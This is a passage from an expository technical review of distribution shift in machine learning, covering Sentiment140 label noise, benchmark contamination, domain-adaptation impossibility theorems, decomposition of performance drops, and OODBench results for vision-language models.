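Sentiment140, a collection of tweets from 2009, has the same mismatch between training and test labels. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) examines the effects of this mismatch. The 1.6 million training tweets were labelled by emoticon, positive for ":)" and negative for ":(", while people labelled the 359 test tweets by hand. The creators also selected the two sets differently, choosing training tweets that contained an emoticon and test tweets that mentioned subjects on a list.

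Emoticons are unreliable labels for the sentiment of a tweet. One tweet labelled negative reads "I'm crying right now, LOL! KUTNERRRR was the best!", while "Just another SARS is coming..." is labelled positive. Some tweets contain only a username once the emoticon is removed, and these can have either label. A person labelling the same words would often disagree with the emoticon, so the move from training to test includes a concept shift caused by the labelling method rather than any change in how people write.

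The two sets are easy to tell apart. A linear classifier using features from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, identified which set a tweet came from with 91.4% accuracy, which gives a proxy A-distance of about 1.66 out of a possible 2. At that distance, Ben-David and colleagues' theory allows a severe loss of accuracy when a classifier trained on one set is used on the other.

Yet there was no loss. After fine-tuning on 20,000 emoticon-labelled tweets, GPT-2 was 83.5% accurate on other tweets of that kind and 84.1% accurate on the hand-labelled ones. Vargas and colleagues suspect that the hand-labelled tweets are closer to the text on which OpenAI had pretrained GPT-2. Wrong labels in the emoticon set offer another explanation. If 10% of its labels were wrong at random, a model that judged 90% of tweets correctly would score only

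0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%,

because it would lose credit for most of the tweets with wrong labels. The same model could then gain several points on cleaner labels, enough to hide a real loss from the shift. In LongEval, the human labels were the less consistent ones, which may be why scores there were lower.

Vargas and colleagues conclude more strongly that fine-tuning on the emoticon tweets harmed performance on the hand-labelled ones. Their evidence is a simpler model, for which they left GPT-2 unchanged and trained only a final linear layer on 300 of the hand-labelled tweets. It averaged 86.3% on the remaining 59, 2.2 points more than the fine-tuned model.

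The difference is little more than one tweet in 59. The team repeated the experiment with 50 random splits, but all of them reused the same 359 tweets, and sampling error for a set of that size is about 2 points. The reported p-value of 0.007 adds little support, because the test detects any difference between two sets of scores, including in their spread, and scores on 59 tweets naturally vary more than scores on 359. It is safer to conclude that 300 labels of the right kind were about as useful as 20,000 of the wrong kind.

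### Language models that may have seen the test

DistilBERT, BERT and GPT-2 are much smaller than the language models that developers now prompt to classify reviews. A larger model's training data includes more ways of expressing an opinion, so it should have less trouble with unfamiliar wording, but it has no more information than DistilBERT about whether a particular new reviewer means three stars or five by "works as described".

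Old test sets are a poor way to measure the improvement, because the web text used to pretrain a model may include them. The Amazon reviews in WILDS come from a public collection that includes the star ratings, and anyone can download Sentiment140 with its labels.

Tests of ageing also control only the date of the labelled examples, not the date of the text used for pretraining. Google trained BERT in 2018 on books and Wikipedia articles, so when Koh and colleagues fine-tuned it on reviews from before 2014, it could already have learned from English written in the test years. This may be one reason why the losses were so small. Every review and tweet in these studies predates a model trained in 2026, so a good score on those from 2018 or 2021 would not show how well the model handles language that is new to it.

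LongEval has not produced a newer sentiment benchmark to replace them. The sentiment task ran again in 2024 (*Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab*, 2024), but *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with two search tasks, one on web pages and one on scientific articles.

A shop can run a cleaner test with reviews that customers wrote after the model's training ended. Lebryk and colleagues tested speech recognisers this way, using parliamentary recordings from June 2026. If the shop keeps the reviewers' identities, it can also calculate accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. It could then repeat the test with a few of each person's earlier reviews and ratings in the prompt, and again with the same number of other people's reviews instead. Any extra accuracy with the person's own reviews would come from information about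 that individual.

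## What the cases share and what theory can guarantee

In the table below, "inputs" means that p(x) changed and "answers" means that p(y|x) changed.

| Case | What changed | What moved | Covered in training? | What reduced the loss | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces in new light | Direction and strength of the light | Inputs | Rarely in the 1990s, usually now | Photographs of the same people in varied light | Near-darkness and bad exposure |
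| Estimating age from faces | Strong light from one side | Inputs | Yes, in one of 17 conditions | Adding conditions, then importance weights | Large errors, even with weights |
| Matching faces from other regions | Who is compared with whom | Inputs | Some groups scarce or absent | Corrected scores, higher thresholds | Unequal false match rates with a disputed cause |
| UK police face search | Mix of people in probes and database | Inputs (group shares) | Unknown | A stricter threshold, a new algorithm | Untested accuracy on CCTV stills |
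| Unfamiliar dialects and voices | Pronunciation, grammar, pauses | Inputs, some answers | Too few recordings | Further training on such speech | Accent gaps, severely impaired speech |
| Speech benchmarks and field use | Rooms, microphones, transcript conventions | Inputs, some answers | Not for models trained on audiobooks | More audio from more sources | Distant microphones, noise |
| Sentiment across product types | Vocabulary and word meanings | Inputs, and answers for single words | No | Pretrained language models | Tweets, financial news |
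| Sentiment for new reviewers and years | Writers, star habits, slang | Inputs and answers | Not for new reviewers | Retraining on later reviews | Reviewers whose ratings the model mostly gets wrong |

### Where the cases disagree

The input distribution changed in all eight cases, but knowing this rarely tells a developer what to do. Whether the training data covered the deployment conditions was a better guide to the repair than the type of shift. Importance weighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, helped the age estimator a little because the training set already contained side-lit faces. It can't help a model classify a complaint about a defective lid if all the labelled reviews are about books.

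Even so, adding the missing data did not always work. It produced most of the age estimator's gain and cut errors on impaired speech by more than a third. But most face matchers trained on equal shares of four racial groups were still most accurate on Caucasian faces. Correcting the scores after training reduced the differences in false match rates without changing the training data.

Broad training data helped Whisper far more than it helped sentiment classifiers on tweets. It is also not enough to predict whether an unknown reviewer who writes "works as described" means three stars or five. Some errors have little to do with shift. The star-rating model did badly even for some of the people whose reviews it was trained on, so retraining it on current customers would not be enough to make it accurate for all of them.

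The cases also differ in whether a benchmark can at least rank models. It could for ImageNet classifiers, but not for speech recognisers trained on different kinds of data.

### Two worlds with the same data

None of these results shows that a repair that worked once will work again. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked what a developer must assume to get a guarantee from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. Their proofs use pairs of situations that look the same to the developer but have opposite correct answers.

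A small example uses the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as inputs. The training examples are odd numbers, all labelled "yes", and the deployment examples are unlabelled even numbers. In world A the correct answer for every even number is "yes", and in world B it is "no". Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because within each world a number has the same correct answer in training and deployment.

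The developer receives identical data in the two worlds, so any method must produce the same model in both. If the model answers "yes" to a share s of the even numbers, its error is 1 − s in world A and s in world B. The two errors add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. More labeled odd numbers or more unlabeled even numbers would not change this bound.

The training and deployment inputs in this example hardly differ by the measure in the Ben-David bound. Suppose each model outputs "yes" below some cut-off and "no" at or above it. Two such models disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, which contains almost equal shares of the odd and even numbers, so half the divergence is only 0.2 percentage points. The worlds differ in λ, the lowest total error that one model can have on training and deployment together. It is 0% in world A and 99.8% in world B, and no unlabelled data can distinguish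 the two worlds. A model that always outputs "yes" has a training error of 0%. In world B, the bound on its deployment error is 0% + 0.2% + 99.8% = 100%, which equals its actual error there.

A small λ is not enough either. Suppose the rule still has a single cut-off, and the training data consist of low inputs (85%, answer "yes"), middle inputs (10%, "no") and high inputs (5%, "yes"). All deployment inputs are high, but none is identical to a training input. The correct answer for them is "yes" in world A and "no" in world B. Ordinary training puts the cut-off below the middle inputs because the rule then errs on 5% of the training data instead of 10%. A method that gives more weight to training inputs near the deployment ones learns from the high inputs and puts the cut-off above them.

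| | Error in world A | Error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 0% |
| Training weighted towards high inputs | 0% | 100% |

λ is 10% in world A and 5% in world B, small both times, yet each method fails completely in one of the worlds. Weighting can therefore turn a perfect model into a useless one, and the developer's data contain no warning.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that assuming covariate shift guarantees nothing when only one of the other two conditions holds, a small divergence or a small λ. When both hold, the earlier bound already gives a guarantee without assuming covariate shift. These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that adaptation usually fails, and real answers seldom alternate the way odd and even numbers do. The results also apply only when the developer has no labelled deployment data. A single labelled even number would be enough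 to distinguish the first pair of worlds.

### Assumptions that do give a guarantee

Later work looked for assumptions that exclude such constructions. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, summarises several results. The simplest combines covariate shift with overlap. If no input is more than w times as common in deployment as in training, then

deployment risk ≤ w × training risk,

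because each input's contribution to the error can grow at most w-fold. In the age estimator's example, side-lit images were eight times as common in deployment. For a classifier with a training risk of 1%, the deployment risk would be at most 8%. With a training risk of 15% the limit is 120%, which guarantees nothing. The rule is useful only for models that are almost perfect on the old data.

Overlap does not always make learning easy. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples a developer needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In one of their theorems, no input is more than twice as common in deployment as in training, and the developer knows a very simple family of models that contains a perfect one for deployment. The developer may still need about √(0.6 × number of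 possible inputs) examples, with or without labels, to have a 90% chance of an error of at most 10%. For a trillion possible inputs, that is about 775,000 examples. For grey images of 64 × 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the number has more than 4,900 digits.

Developers manage with far fewer images because similar images usually have the same answer. One way to state this exactly is to assume that the boundaries between classes run mostly through regions where few inputs fall. Under that assumption, covariate shift and a form of overlap, a program can give each deployment input the label of the nearest training example, and its expected error has a known limit. The part of the limit that depends on the number of training examples m shrinks as

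(1/m)^(1/(d + 1)),

where d is the number of features. Halving it takes 8 times as many examples with two features and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ times as many with 100. The guarantee explains why transfer is possible, but it is far too weak to certify an image or speech system.

Unlabelled deployment data can be provably useful when the final model has to be simple, such as a small decision tree that an auditor can read. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and only deployment inputs show where those errors would affect few cases. Ben-David describes a method that labels the deployment inputs by their nearest training examples and then fits the simple model to them. This agrees with the finding that importance weights matter most for misspecified models.

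### Splitting a drop in performance

A developer who has some labelled deployment data can measure the loss directly, and may then want to know what caused it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the rise in error into a part from changed answers and two parts from changed inputs. Their method compares answers only on inputs that are reasonably common in both training and deployment. It defines a shared distribution with

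s(x) proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p is the training distribution of inputs and q the deployment distribution. An input that is absent from either gets no weight.

Take a program that guesses whether a customer is under 18, with the light level as the only recorded input:

| Light | Training share | Deployment share | Shared distribution | Error in training | Error in deployment |
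|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 90% | 30% | 73% | 2% | 4% |
| Dim | 10% | 50% | 27% | 10% | 12% |
| Dark | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 40% |

The average error rises from 2.8% to 15.2%, or by 12.4 points. The split changes one thing at a time:

- Moving from the training mix to the shared mix, with the error rates from training, raises the average from 2.8% to 4.2%. These 1.4 points come from familiar but harder inputs.
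- Switching to the deployment error rates on the same shared mix raises it to 6.2%. These 2.0 points come from changed answers.
- Moving to the full deployment mix raises it to 15.2%. These 9.0 points come from inputs that were rare or absent in training, mostly the dark images.

Reweighting the old images could address some of the first part, but reducing most of this loss requires new photographs taken in the dark. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the border between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary. The middle part also depends on what the developer recorded. If the shop's customers wear more make-up than the people in the training set, a split by light level alone counts the effect of the make-up as a change in answers.

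With real data, the method trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. A training example gets a large weight if this classifier gives it a high probability of having come from deployment. Unlike ordinary importance weights, these weights are based on probabilities, so they don't grow without limit when an input was rare in training.

Cai and colleagues first tested the method on US census data, using shifts they had created themselves so that they knew what it should find. A model that predicted whether people had jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relationship between people's recorded traits and whether they had jobs. The team had left education out of the data, and Maryland's residents are better educated, so people with the same recorded traits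 had different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland without any training data from there.

In two other tests the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. When it included nobody older, the split attributed the loss to unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When it included a few older people, more of the loss came from familiar but harder inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two problems, but only the second could be fixed without collecting data.

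Domain-adversarial training, which makes the features of training and deployment images hard to tell apart, failed in a test on satellite images. It reduced the loss from changed inputs, but the loss from changed answers grew, so the model did no better on the later images than an ordinary one. Such a failure was already possible under the theory developed for product reviews.

The split is undefined when training and deployment share no inputs, as with the odd and even numbers. Book and kitchen reviews barely overlap if the input is their full text. A developer can increase the overlap by comparing only a few features, but the method then counts any difference those features miss as a change in answers. The method also needs labelled deployment data, though less than training a new model would take.

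### Robustness methods and ordinary training

Researchers have proposed many general-purpose methods for making models robust to shifts that the developer has not diagnosed. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared several of them on seven image datasets in DomainBed, a common test-bed. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat many of the specialised methods. The WILDS results were similar for Amazon reviewers, but group DRO helped on abusive comments.

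Nobody seems to have overturned that finding. Yu, Li and colleagues reviewed the field in *ODP-Bench* (2025) and concluded that no robustness algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training in experiments. This is the methods' overall record, and a method can still do better in a single test. In the 2026 sentiment study, for example, adaptation helped a small model on financial news but harmed one already trained on financial text.

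Another approach is to choose a type of model whose built-in assumptions suit the shift. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested an additive model on tables of numbers and categories. The model predicts by adding smooth curves, one set for each feature and another for each pair of features. On a benchmark of 300 datasets without deliberate shifts, it ranked in the top third of about 30 models. The team then removed a connected region from the middle of each of 40 datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the removed region. The additive model's performance dropped less than that of LightGBM, a leading method based on decision trees (p = 0.006).

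A smooth curve continues across a gap, whereas a decision tree's prediction is constant within each region and jumps at the edges. The additive model did better because its assumption of smoothness held in the missing region, which fits the theory. It would have no such advantage if the answers changed abruptly there. However, an automated search chose the missing regions to be hard for learning programs, so those regions may not resemble the gaps in real data. This part of the experiment also compared the additive model only with LightGBM, and the team did not test shifts in which a coincidental pattern disappears.

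### Predicting the error without labels

If a developer can't prevent a loss, it would help to predict it before anyone has labelled the new data. Yu and colleagues compared ten methods for doing so on 29 shifted datasets, with 1,444 trained models. Three of the better ones work as follows:

- The confidence method finds a cut-off that the model's confidence exceeds on the right share of held-back items. If the model is 90% accurate on them, 90% should exceed the cut-off. If only 75% of deployment items do, the predicted accuracy is 75%.
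- The agreement method compares the predictions of different models, since models that often disagree can't all be right.
- The label-mix method measures how far the mix of predicted labels in deployment is from the mix of true labels in the held-back data.

The benchmark scores each method by how well it ranks the models. A rank correlation of 1 means the method put the models in the correct order, and −1 means it reversed the order.

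| Test data | Confidence | Agreement | Label mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial noise and blur | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Later satellite images from a different mix of regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

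Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions, on which many of the methods do well. The ten methods did worst on the last two datasets and one other built the same way. Each of these contains only a group on which models were known to do badly. In the training photographs of faces, most blond people are women. Models learn this coincidence and label blond men as not blond, so they are most confident where they are wrong.

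The label-mix method has a further problem with that group, because every correct answer is "blond". A perfect model would predict a mix of labels far from the mix in the held-back data, and the method would rank it last. That probably explains the strongly negative correlations. When Yu and colleagues tested single categories of an image collection without such a coincidence, the average correlation over five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79. The methods therefore seem to fail because of misleading patterns, not merely because a group is unusual.

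A good rank correlation is also less than most developers need. It helps them choose among models, but a developer with only one model needs to know its error. For the Amazon data, the prediction covers average accuracy over all new reviewers and doesn't identify the 10% for whom the model does worst. Better methods also cannot remove the theoretical limit. A model that outputs "yes" for every even number is 100% accurate in world A and 0% accurate in world B. Any accuracy estimate based on unlabelled data must be the same in both worlds, so it is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

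### Shift when the training data are secret

Everything so far assumes that someone can compare deployment inputs with the training data. For many current models, only the developer could do that. A user of a commercial model can't compute importance weights, estimate a divergence from the training set or tell whether an input is new to the model.

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) redefine "out of distribution" for models that answer questions about images. They apply the term to objects that are incidental to the scene or appear in an unusual form, reasoning that captions rarely describe such objects, so models learn little about them. To find examples, they took photographs with labelled objects from two general collections and two driving datasets, then used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each label fitted its image. A model flagged an object if its label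 scored very low or another label scored higher. The benchmark calls an object "simple" if only one model flagged it and "hard" if both did, and people checked samples.

The resulting 40,000 or so questions ask whether an image contains, or does not contain, a given object. Guessing would be right half the time. The accuracies of some of the ten models tested were:

| Model | Ordinary objects | Simple | Hard |
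|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

These models are from an earlier generation, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Asking the older models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard objects by about 10 points but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary ones by almost 14.

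It is less clear that the benchmark measures distribution shift. Its selection rule picks objects that two models did poorly on, and other models trained in similar ways will tend to do poorly on them too. When Lin and colleagues replaced one or both scoring models, the accuracy of four tested models changed by at most 2.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on CLIP in particular. But the replacements also match images to text. Objects in the background may also be hard to recognize because they are small or half hidden, however familiar they are.

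For openly documented models, the team checked the training data directly. It built a comparable set of image and label pairs and found that, for 49 of 50 models, no more than about 5% of the pairs had a match in the training corpus. For closed models, it inferred the shift from the fall in accuracy, which is circular if the shift is then used to explain the fall. COCO, one of the photograph collections, is also widely used for training. The benchmark takes its COCO images from the held-out part, so the scenes may be ordinary for these models, with only the question about a minor object being unusual.

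A user can avoid the problem by comparing two datasets they have, rather than comparing against the training distribution. The split by Cai and colleagues works for any two labelled datasets that overlap. A clinic could compare a public benchmark with 500 of its own recordings and learn whether the recogniser does worse on them because the voices are unfamiliar or because the clinic wants a different style of transcript. The clinic would not learn what the model was trained on, but it may not need that information.

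Developers of broadly trained models can argue that breadth makes the question less important, since almost anything a user sends will resemble something in the training data. Whisper's results on a dozen kinds of recordings support this argument, as does the loss of only about 4 points by pretrained sentiment classifiers between product reviews and film reviews. The opposing view is that web data, however large, contain very few examples of some conditions. Recognisers trained on huge collections still had large gaps between accents, and some produced sentences when nobody was speaking.

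Both views can be right about the same model, because rare conditions barely affect an average. If GPT-4o met the hard objects in 1% of questions and ordinary ones in the rest, its error would be

0.99 × 8.0% + 0.01 × 34.9% = 8.3%,

against 8.0% with no hard objects at all. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about ten hard ones, too few to measure the 34.9%.
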